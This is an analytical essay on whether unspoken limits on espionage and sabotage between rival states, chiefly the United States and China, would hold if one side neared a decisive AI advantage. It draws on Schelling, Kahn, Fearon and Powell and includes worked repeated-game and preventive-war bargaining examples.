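# Whether tacit restraint between AI rivals would survive one side nearing a decisive advantage

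## The question: unspoken limits and the fear of permanent subordination

Rival states spy on each other, steal from each other and sometimes sabotage each other's projects, but they usually stop well short of the worst they could do, often without a treaty requiring it. Each side has a rough sense of what the other will tolerate and finds it in its interest to stay within those limits. Scholars of international security now ask whether such limits, especially between the United States and China, would hold if one side seemed about to gain an overwhelming and lasting lead through artificial intelligence.

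Suppose two states both have nuclear weapons and large AI programmes. For years each has read the messages of the other's engineers, copied its models, and occasionally corrupted a training run (the long computation that produces a model) so that the model performs poorly. Neither has bombed a data centre or killed a researcher. Then the lagging state's intelligence service reports, though without certainty, that the leading state's AI systems are doing most of the work of improving themselves, and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may be months away. The leading state has threatened nobody. Do the leaders of the lagging state keep to the old, unspoken limits?

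Most writers assume the United States is ahead and China is behind. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, does so for simplicity and adds that the two could swap places or Russia could take China's place. Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since it has little hope of competing in AI by other means.

### Restraint, interference and what the lagging side fears

Tacit restraint means that rivals limit hostile action without a spoken or written agreement. The strategist Herman Kahn described something similar within wars, which he called "agreed battle." Both sides accept limitations, so they have in effect an agreement, even if neither understands it well. In Kahn's account, the rules can differ for each side, and neither side has to intend to keep them forever. Rivals keep such limits for reasons that can disappear. *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*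 (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) applies the idea to hacking and argues that states tacitly accept constant cyber operations as long as the effects stay below those of an armed attack.

Bounded interference is espionage, cyber sabotage or other action against a rival's AI programme that a state deliberately keeps short of open force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, arranges the possible actions as a ladder with espionage at the bottom. Above it comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers make chips fail more often than they should. Next come overt cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks on the same sites, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Bounded interference covers everything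 below physical attack. The limit that rivals tacitly observe may be lower, since two states can be used to covert sabotage without ever having launched cyberattacks on each other's power plants.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all. Definitions vary a little. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, measure AGI against the most competent humans, while other writers require only human-level performance over a broad range of tasks. More importantly, neither term marks a definite point at which the race is won. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities"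 "more of a placeholder than a definition". Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme, since that depends on the size of the gap.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead that lets a state get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", under which a state can coerce its rivals but must still fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", under which it no longer has to fear them. Delaney distinguishes being nearly sure to win from winning with negligible losses. Even with a decisive advantage, a leader might prefer to leave its rival alone if using that advantage still put its own cities at some risk.

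The lagging state fears permanent subordination, which means falling under a rival's power with no later chance to recover. Writers describe outcomes of differing severity. Patell and Guest write of "trampling", meaning the use of a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has fallen, but also if China has merely ceased to be a great power. The difference matters for predicting behaviour, because a government might risk nuclear war to prevent its own overthrow but not to keep its status as a great power.

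### Preventive and preemptive attack

A power shift is a change in what each side could expect to win by fighting. A preventive attack is meant to stop an unfavourable power shift that the attacker expects later. A preemptive attack is launched because the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive because Iraq had no bomb and Israel meant to stop it from getting one. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still dispute whether an Egyptian attack was coming.

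The political scientist Jack Levy explains in *Preventive War* that preemptors and preventers have different motives. Preemptors do not want war but believe they have no choice. Preventers want to fight soon because they expect a worse fight later, and the particular quarrel between the two states is secondary. Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military force, so he counts covert action as an alternative to it, even though covert action can have the same aim.

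By this standard, an attack on an unfinished AI project is preventive, however little time remains. The AI literature uses the terms loosely. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call such an attack preemptive because it would have to come before superintelligence exists. But the attacker in their scenario expects to lose power, not to be attacked. The distinction is less clear if the lagging state believes that its rival would immediately use the new system to disarm it. Otherwise, it affects whether reassurance can work. Learning that no attack is planned may calm a state that fears an imminent one, but a state that fears the power shift itself can still want to strike even if it accepts that its rival means no harm today.

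### The argument for collapse

Set out in steps, the case that restraint would break down runs as follows.

1. Sole possession of superintelligence, or of something close to it, would give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals, nuclear-armed ones included.
2. The advantage would last, so that a state which fell behind could not catch up or recover in some other way.
3. The leaders of the lagging state see this coming while they can still act.
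4. The leading state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its position.
5. For the lagging state, attacking now is better than waiting, even after it allows for retaliation.
6. Limited means, such as espionage and covert sabotage, will not stop the leading state.

If all six hold, the lagging state has good reason to abandon the old limits and attack. Each can fail, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the next.

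The most speculative question on the list is whether a decisive advantage is possible at all. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that expose submarines, systems that locate mobile missile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Fearon doubts it, because a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand, and a frightened target can multiply decoys or hide nuclear devices on the attacker's own soil. His point about testing is hard to answer, but it does not settle whether restraint would survive, because leaders act on what they believe. Patell and Guest accept that a decisive advantage may be technically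 impossible, but think that the perception of one could still raise the risk of preventive attack.

How long an advantage lasts is a separate question from how large it is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats it as plausible that a leading actor could at some point lock in its advantage indefinitely. The lagging side may instead expect to catch up by stealing the leader's models or building its own a little later, although Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power could leave it behind even with the same models. Levy finds that, in general, states are more likely to respond with force when they expect a power shift to be permanent than when they expect it to pass.

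A decisive advantage is harder to foresee than the argument suggests. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and spies who can follow a rival's technical progress may still misjudge what it will lead to. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual one. But a faster leap would also give rivals less warning. Delaney thinks the dangerous middle ground is a rise over months to years, slow enough for China to notice and fast enough to matter.

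Promises face what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. Patell and Guest find two difficulties in the AI case. Penalties that would hurt the leading state today might look trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its leaders may also be replaced, or may come to want more as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest add a qualification that considerably weakens the premise: a lagging state that already doubts whether the advantage is real, or whether its rival would abuse it, needs only enough reassurance to keep it from fighting, not an ironclad guarantee.

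Even a state convinced of all this has to weigh how much an attack would reduce the chance of subordination against how much it would raise the chance of nuclear war. Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". Katzke and Futerman think a state might accept that risk if it believed it could destroy enough of the leader's infrastructure to erase the lead and still keep the war limited. Levy observes that if the target could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to be worth the risk.

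The claim that limited means will not suffice deserves more attention than it gets. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the rest of the argument, but they regard physical attacks as "likely unnecessary" because they think AI projects are easy to sabotage by quieter methods. If they are right, a frightened state could get what it wanted without open force. Others are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough, and Delaney raises the possibility that the leader would carry on in hardened underground data centres or spread its training over many sites. But those measures would also make a limited missile strike less effective. The harder sabotage becomes, the larger the attack needed to replace it, and the less attractive attacking becomes compared with waiting.

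In a shorter version of the argument, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered, 60% that it would then act, and 60% that the United States would back down, which multiplies to about 25%. Each step is likely, but all three together are unlikely. The 25% is not an estimate of how likely restraint is to collapse, because Delaney counts China as acting if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and familiar kinds of cyberattack might do that.

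### Three different outcomes

Much of the writing on this subject runs together things that a government would take care to keep apart.

One is more intense sabotage within the old limits. The lagging state hacks more often, recruits more insiders and ruins more training runs, but uses only the kinds of sabotage that both states already tolerate. This could be very damaging and still count as restraint. It also depends little on the argument above, since a state need only think that slowing its rival is worth the usual effort and risk, as states often do.

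The lagging state could also breach the limits without starting a war. It would do something both sides had so far avoided, such as openly crippling a power plant, hiring criminals to blow up a data centre, or assassinating leading researchers. A single air strike would also fit this category if the fighting ended with it. Israel's 1981 raid used open force and did not begin a war, though Levy warns that a limited strike can escalate if the target responds with force. Because the limits are unwritten, the victim has some say in whether an act counts as a breach.

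Open war, meaning sustained fighting between the two states' armed forces, would require either that every step of the argument hold or that a breach of restraint escalate out of control. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Someone could share that judgement and still expect the unspoken limits to give way. Burdette and Demelash also find that preventive war is relatively more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the leading state might be the one that breaks restraint.

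### Evidence about an event that has never happened

No state has yet watched a rival approach superintelligence and believed that permanent subordination would follow. All the evidence is therefore indirect.

Formal theorists work out what follows from stated assumptions. They can show that two rational and well-informed states might fight over a coming power shift, and which quantities would determine whether they do. But they cannot establish from their models whether the assumptions describe Washington and Beijing.

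Historians can report what real leaders did, when the stakes were high, if they expected a rival to overtake them, but the cases are few and their causes are hard to separate. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause by itself. He also warns that standard statistical measures, which are based on the size of armies, economies and populations, miss sudden gains in strength from a technological breakthrough. An AI breakthrough would produce such a gain. Cases in which a declining state held back should also be counted. Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from acquiring nuclear weapons.

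Observers of present conduct in cyberspace and the AI rivalry are looking at the right countries and the right technology, and they can record which actions the rivals take and which they avoid. But a limit that holds while neither side thinks it is about to lose for good has not yet been tested under that fear.

RAND, an American research institute, ran a series of crisis exercises in which participants had to recommend a US government response to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed AGI would give an advantage to whoever moved first argued for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is useful evidence that beliefs about the technology change what people recommend, but weaker evidence about what a president or a Politburo would order, because the participants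 faced no real retaliation.

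## How unspoken limits hold, and what an approaching end does to them

Rivals have to find an unwritten limit before they can keep it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* and the next chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how enemies can do this when they cannot talk, or would not believe each other if they did. He began with people who want the same thing. Two parachutists with identical maps and no radio land in different places and must meet quickly to be rescued. When Schelling tried such a map on eight people, seven chose the bridge. When he asked people where in New York they would go to meet a stranger, most chose Grand Central Station. The bridge works if each parachutist thinks the other will expect them there, even if neither thinks it is the best place to meet. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

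Rivals can coordinate on a focal point even though they want different things. Suppose two parachutists land apart and must meet without communicating. Even if walking is tiring, the one who lands farther from the bridge will walk there, because no other place would occur to both of them. A tacit limit can therefore hold even if it favours one side.

Schelling took his main examples from war. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, although Japan used it against Chinese forces. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" needed no explanation. No one used atomic weapons in Korea, and Schelling thought a tacit limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to keep. He concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind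 rather than in degree, as a river or a class of weapon does.

By this reasoning, two states could settle on the limit "no missiles at data centres" without talking, but they could hardly settle on "not too many ruined training runs", because there is no natural stopping point between ruining one run and ruining ten. A frightened state could therefore step up its covert sabotage a long way before it reached a line its rival would recognise.

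Herman Kahn, who described "agreed battle", paid more attention to how rivals behave within the limits. In extracts from his *On Escalation* (1965) collected by the Hudson Institute, which he helped to found, he observes that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by increasing its effort, provided the other did not match it. Fear of the other side's reaction, or overreaction, deters escalation more than the drawbacks of the step itself. Each side learns the rules by acting and watching how the other responds.

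Kahn and Schelling each gave a reason for keeping a limit that one side dislikes. Schelling pointed out that once the rules break, the two sides may not find new ones in time to stop the conflict from widening. Kahn thought that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the barrier against using them, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after a later use than after the first.

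Agreed competition applies these ideas to hacking. Fischerkeller and Harknett say it ranges from inactivity to just short of armed attack. They think states already understand these bounds but are still working out, by trial and response, which acts within them are acceptable. Espionage is the clearest case of an accepted act. The think tank interface cites the view that states accept it implicitly, if grudgingly, when it serves national security.

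*Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller, 2018) traces the upper bound on hacking to the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force and allows self-defence against armed attack. States that wanted a limit already had this well-known threshold to use. The paper also recalls limits that the United States and the Soviet Union kept without a treaty. American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of certain lines, and neither country jammed the other's military communications. According to Schelling, the Americans conveyed the rule about bombers by following it, perhaps conspicuously.

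### What the future is worth

A state can use a focal point to identify a limit, but it also needs a reason to keep to that limit when it would gain by breaking it. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because both sides see future opportunities that would vanish if they destroyed trust, and value those opportunities more than the immediate gain from cheating. Game theorists make this precise with a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

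Suppose that each year, two states each choose whether to keep the limit or break it. If both keep it, each receives a payoff R. If only one breaks it, the breaker receives T and the other receives the lowest payoff, which the calculation does not use. If both break it, each receives P. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. Suppose also that after any breach, both states break the limit in every later year. Let w be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's.

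A state that always keeps the limit receives R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A state that breaks it receives T once and P in every later year, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w). Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the required weight is 2/4, or 0.5, so a state has reason to hold back if it values next year at least half as much as this year.

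The weight depends on both a state's patience and the chance that the rivalry continues. Suppose a state values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today. Let q be the chance that the rivalry continues into next year on terms where retaliation still matters. Otherwise, one side has gained a decisive advantage, and payoffs from then on are zero whatever either state did before. The weight is therefore 0.9 × q.

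| Gain from breaking the limit (T) | Chance the rivalry continues (q) | Weight on the future | Weight required | Value of keeping the limit | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.50 | 20.7 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.78 | 20.7 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.78 | 12.8 | 13.3 |

When T is 5, restraint holds comfortably at a q of 0.95 but fails narrowly at 0.5. It fails because the two states have less of a shared future to protect, even though they are no more hostile and no less patient than before.

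Raising T to 10 accounts for the value of setting the rival back, which matters more as the rival comes closer to winning. The required weight rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. Restraint still holds at a q of 0.95, but it now fails at 0.85. A yearly chance of about 14% that the contest will end is enough to break restraint, down from about 44% when T was 5. An approaching breakthrough could plausibly raise T and lower q at the same time, which would weaken restraint more than either change alone.

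How long the danger lasts also matters. In the table, q stays the same every year. If it instead falls to 0.5 for a single year and then returns to 0.95, keeping the limit during the dangerous year is worth about 12.3 when T is 5, against 8.1 for breaking it. Restraint survives because a long future probably still lies ahead. If T is 10, however, breaking the limit is worth about 13.1, so even one such year would end restraint.

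The numbers are only illustrative. They set the payoff after a decisive break at zero, though minus one hundred would give the same answer if the break were equally likely and equally bad whether or not the state had kept the limit. But sabotage is meant to make the rival's victory less likely, so the worse subordination looks, the more a state gains by breaking the limit. A T of 10 is a crude allowance for this. On the other hand, a victorious rival might be more lenient towards a state that had held back than towards one that had sabotaged it. If the lagging state believed that its conduct today would affect its treatment after the break, it would have a reason for restraint that the calculation leaves out.

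Secrecy also weakens restraint. The model assumes that both sides see every breach, but a sabotaged training run can look like an engineering failure. Schelling noted that when compliance is hard to see, a bargain may have to rest on something both sides can observe, even if it is not what they care about. Meeting the condition also makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two states that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however much they value the future.

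### An end that nobody can date

If both states knew that the tenth year would be the last, each would break the limit in that year, because the other could not retaliate in a later one. But then neither would gain anything by holding back in the ninth year, because the other would break the limit in the tenth anyway. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year and every year before it, so both states would break the limit in the first year, even though the end is a decade away.

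In experiments, players often cooperate for a time in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, even though defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) show in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that incomplete information about a player's options, motives or behaviour can explain this. If each player thinks there is some chance that the other will answer restraint with restraint and breach with breach, a selfish player benefits from passing for that kind of player, because doing so earns many rounds of cooperation. The selfish player therefore keeps the limit for most of the game and breaks it near the end.

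Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), tested this explanation in an experiment. They controlled whether subjects could build a reputation and changed how likely subjects thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. The results strongly supported the explanation. However, the stakes in a laboratory game are far lower than a country's survival.

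Uncertainty about when the end will come also helps. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very slight gap in the players' common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated how strategies spread or die out in games of fixed length. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before exploitation wiped it out.

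Nobody can predict when a decisive breakthrough in AI will come, so the mere prospect of one is unlikely to unravel restraint years in advance. Restraint could still unravel in the last stage. Until then, a selfish state protecting its reputation behaves the same way as a state that sincerely returns restraint for restraint, so years of good conduct would reveal little about what either would do once it believed that only months remained.

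The two sides may also disagree about how soon the contest will end. If Beijing thinks it will be over within a year while Washington expects it to last for decades, Beijing has the stronger reason to break the limit. But if American officials learn what Beijing believes, they will expect a breach, and restraint will be worth less to them too. A false intelligence report of an imminent breakthrough could therefore weaken restraint as much as a true one.

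### Limits that rest on an immediate cost

Some limits do not depend on later rounds. Suppose that a state which breaks the limit immediately suffers a loss C, because the victim retaliates within days. The breaker now receives T − C in that round. If C is larger than T − R, breaking the limit is a mistake even for a state that gives no weight to the future. In the example, C would have to exceed 2, or 7 once T had risen to 10. Neither a known end date nor a falling q can undermine such a limit. It fails if T − R grows larger than C, or if retaliation becomes doubtful.

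Poison gas shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of restraint apart. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which Schelling calls any understanding about gas voluntary and reciprocal, enforceable only by the threat of reciprocal use. That threat could mean the loss of future restraint or prompt retaliation. Germany did not use gas on the battlefield even in the spring of 1945, when its leaders had almost no future left to protect, which fits fear of prompt retaliation better. But Germany also had few aircraft left to deliver gas, so the case is suggestive at most.

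Immediate punishment also requires a victim willing to inflict it. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to prevent an act, the incentive to carry it out may be gone. A leading state that expected to reach superintelligence within months might prefer to repair the damage and press on, since a war would put its expected victory at risk. If the lagging state foresaw this, it would fear retaliation less, and the approaching end would weaken the limit after all.

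### Which kind of restraint agreed competition relies on

Agreed competition relies on both kinds. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) gives two main reasons why states keep their hacking below the level of armed attack. Crossing that line could start a long and expensive war in cyberspace that brought few lasting gains. It would also give the victim a legal case for responding with conventional weapons in self-defence. A state would begin to face both consequences soon after it crossed the line, so this part of the theory does not depend on a long future.

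They also argue that states don't need war to weaken a rival, because the effects of many small operations add up. That is a good reason for patience if the contest will last for decades, but a poor one for a state that expects to lose everything next year.

The finer limits below the upper bound depend on reciprocity. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) expect states to show early restraint in the hope that others will return it. They give the example of North Korea, which steals money by hacking while the United States tries to stop it. As far as public evidence shows, both avoid tampering with the integrity of a currency, which would undermine the whole financial system. Such understandings take time to develop, and a state has less reason to invest in them as the end approaches. If the theory is right, these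 finer limits should give way before the ban on armed attack does.

The upper bound is not safe either, because the theory depends on an assumption that would not hold in the AI scenario. Fischerkeller and Harknett follow the analyst James Lewis in arguing that today's challenges to the international order do not threaten any state's existence, so challengers are cautious because of what they could lose in a war. A state that feared permanent subordination would see its situation differently. Fischerkeller and Harknett allow for a similar case, holding that agreed competition becomes unstable only if one side keeps losing relative power for a long time, and that the declining state might then see no option except the equivalent of armed attack.

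Smeets (2019) challenged Fischerkeller and Harknett in *There Are Too Many Red Lines in Cyberspace*, doubting that states accept much of what their rivals do online. His argument raised the question of whether a state losing its core power to a more successful competitor would give up competing and turn to war, or the threat of it. "The answer is yes," Fischerkeller and Harknett replied, and they inferred that a state with a sustained advantage should hold back so as not to drive its rival to that point. This is sensible advice in a contest over stolen designs and election interference, where the leader can ease off and remain ahead. In a race for a decisive advantage, the leader would have to slow down just when it was closest to winning.

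The theory is also narrower than its name suggests. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that states have an incentive to avoid escalation in cyberspace because interconnected computer networks let them reach valuable targets without crossing a border. They expect the opposite on land, at sea and in the air, where contact is occasional and escalation can bring gains. They also warn that great-power rivalry as a whole lacks the restraining feature they find in cyberspace. AI programmes run on networks, but they also depend on buildings, power lines and a few skilled people, all of which a rival could attack by other means.

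Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, reject the idea that competition in cyberspace is separate from states' wider relations. They argue that states hack for reasons that come from those relations, and that victims respond with sanctions, indictments and, in extreme cases, military strikes. They also object to calling such conduct "agreed", because the United States regards Chinese theft of commercial secrets as a hostile act, and describing it as part of an accepted game makes it harder to deter. They do not expect understandings to mature by themselves, since states cheat even on written promises. For example, Chinese theft continued for years after President Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 to stop it.

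Fischerkeller concludes instead from that broken promise that formal negotiation was the wrong way to set limits in cyberspace. China could expect much lighter punishment for stealing a design than for blowing up a factory, which is enough to explain, without either reading, why the promise failed while the ban on armed attack largely held.

Even if Miller and Pollard are right that states hold back because of penalties imposed from outside cyberspace, an approaching end could weaken that restraint, because many of the penalties take effect slowly. Sanctions take years to do their full damage, and an indictment mainly affects where a few officials can travel. A government that expected the contest to be over within a year could discount both. It would still have to fear a military response to open force, but another corrupted training run would be unlikely to provoke one.

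## Why a fast shift in power can make attack rational

A government that fears retaliation may still choose open force if the peace on offer looks worse. It is odd that two governments ever reach that point, because war destroys things they both value. If the United States and China agreed on how a war between them would probably end, they could settle on those terms without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can stop rational leaders from reaching it. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between states that have no secrets from each other.

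In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state demands a share of whatever is in dispute each year, and a declining state accepts or fights. The winner of a war settles the dispute for good. Both states know that the rising state's chance of winning will go up next year and stay up. From then on, the rising state will demand as much as the declining state would accept rather than fight. It can promise now to ask for less later, but nothing will hold it to that promise. The most it can offer is everything in dispute this year. The declining state attacks if it values a war now more than one year of everything followed by a poor share forever.

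Neither state misjudges the other or wants war for its own sake. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. It also has its own commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands. If it could, its bargaining position would not fall, and it would have no need to fight now.

### A worked example

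Suppose the prize the two states dispute is worth 1 a year to whoever controls it, and each state again gives next year 0.9 times the weight of this year. Permanent control is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The winner of a war gets permanent control of the whole prize. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning today, and it would lose 2 from the fighting whatever the result. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to it.

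If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year, a war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to it, which is worse than giving up and getting nothing. Its rival can therefore take everything next year without resistance. The best peace the declining state can get is full control for this one year, which is worth 1. This is less than the value of fighting now, so it attacks.

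If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 0.45, a war next year would still be worth 2.5 to it, and its rival must leave it that much to avoid a fight. Peace can then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, so the declining state waits. It attacks if its chance will fall below about 0.42. A drop of eight percentage points is enough to cause a war, partly because the rising state in Fearon's model takes everything it can as soon as it can.

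If the losses from war rise to 5, as they might in a nuclear exchange, fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. The declining state then waits even if its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, because one year of good terms is better than nothing. But its rival has little reason to offer good terms even for that year, since a state that expects to gain nothing from war will accept almost any terms.

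Fearon gives a general condition for attack. With p₁ and p₂ for the rising state's chance of winning now and later, c for the cost of war to the declining state, and δ for the weight on next year (0.9 above), the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

This short form applies only if a later war would still be worth something to the declining state. If it would not, as in the cases where the state's chance of winning falls to 0.1, the comparison has to be made directly.

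### Large and fast compared with what war destroys

In Fearon's model the rising state sets the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, looked for a condition under which bargaining must fail even if the rising state is as generous as it could credibly be. Let M₁(t) be what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting in year t, M₂(t) what the declining state could secure, and B the total value of what they dispute. The rising state cannot credibly promise to accept less than M₁(t+1) next year, because it could always fight for that much. The most it can offer today is all of this year's benefit plus the discounted remainder, or 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If the declining state can get more than this by fighting, no promise will stop it. Rearranged, the condition is

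δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

War follows when the shift in power from one year to the next is larger than the total losses the two states would avoid by not fighting.

In the worked example, with the chance falling to 0.1, whether the declining state attacks depends on the rising state's losses from war. If the rising state would lose nothing, it could secure 9 next year, and the most it can promise is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than 3, so the declining state attacks. If its losses would be 2, it could secure only 7, and it can promise up to 3.7. Peace is then possible, but only if the rising state keeps giving more than a fifth of the benefits every year to a rival that could no longer fight for them. The rising state might do this out of decency or habit, or because an outside arrangement bound it, but a frightened government would hesitate to rely on that.

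For very patient states the condition is simpler. If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, bargaining must fail when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, bargaining must fail when the chance rises by more than 0.25. If war would destroy half, the chance would have to rise by more than 1, which is impossible. So if war is destructive enough, even a change from certain defeat to certain victory does not make war unavoidable between patient, well-informed states.

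That is a strong reason to expect nuclear weapons to discourage preventive attack, and AI weakens it less than one might think. Even if superintelligence could one day let the leading state disarm its rival, a rival that attacked before then would still face the leader's full existing nuclear forces.

A fast shift in power limits how well the rising state can use concessions to prevent an attack. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but by 0.05 a year over eight years, and that it would lose 2 by fighting. The rising state now has to leave it three quarters of the benefits in the first year and somewhat less in each following year. The declining state ends up just as weak, but fighting is never better for it than accepting. Levy adds that speed is also dangerous because leaders who can't tell how far a rival will rise use the speed of its rise as a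 guide, and because a fast rise leaves them less time to find allies or build up their own strength.

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) analyses shifts that play out over any number of periods and finds that a relatively slow but persistent shift can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. A lagging state may therefore have reason to attack if it expects to lose ground for a decade and sees no prospect of the trend reversing, even if no single year looks decisive.

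Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem, because a state that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first and so shifts power to that rival. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings, on which much tacit restraint depends, can't help them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same military technology. He thinks these advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other causes of war worse.

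### A shift that may not come, or may not last

In Fearon's and Powell's models, states know exactly when power will shift, but nobody knows this about AI. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, studied a state that has a new weapon and a rival that may acquire it in any given year. They found that war is more likely when the expected shift is "large, likely, and durable". The first state will consider attacking only if the shift exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Even a very large shift does not lead to war if it is unlikely to come soon.

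The worked example can show how likely a shift in power must be to make attack rational. Suppose that each year there is some chance that the declining state's prospects will drop permanently from 0.5 to 0.1, and that its rival lets it keep everything until then.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of war now | Yearly chance of the shift above which attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% |
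| 2 | 3 | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 44% |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | Never |

A state that expects to lose little in a war can rationally attack on a fairly weak suspicion that power is about to shift toward its rival, but if the war would do it enough damage, even certainty about the shift would not justify an attack.

Bas and Coe then let the chance of success rise over time, as it would when a weapons programme makes progress. The watching state puts off war until its rival seems close to success, and risks the rival succeeding early. With a war cost of 2, for example, it would not attack a rival whose chance of success stayed at 10% a year, even though that rival would have a 41% chance of succeeding within five years. Bas and Coe think something like this happened in the 1940s, when the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than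 it did.

The rival therefore has good reason to hide its progress. If the watching state could see every step, it would know when success was imminent and could attack then. If it sees little, it must assume that success could come in any of many years, and no single year looks urgent. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), which presents a later model, finds that imperfect observation can produce surprise successes, crises over suspected progress, and perhaps wars that begin by mistake. AI progress is hard to read from outside, and perhaps from inside too. By this reasoning, a lagging state that can't follow its rival's progress exactly is less likely to attack at any particular moment than one that can, and more likely to find out too late that its rival has succeeded.

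How long the shift lasts matters for both sides. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 for one year and then returns to 0.5. If there is no war, it loses everything for that year but then recovers its old leverage. Peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3, or about 3.4, so with a war cost of 2 it should wait. But in its one strong year, the rival could fight for an expected 9, less its own cost of war, or let the year pass and expect about 7.3. It would attack if war cost it less than 1.7. A declining state that foresaw this would do better to fight now, while the odds are even.

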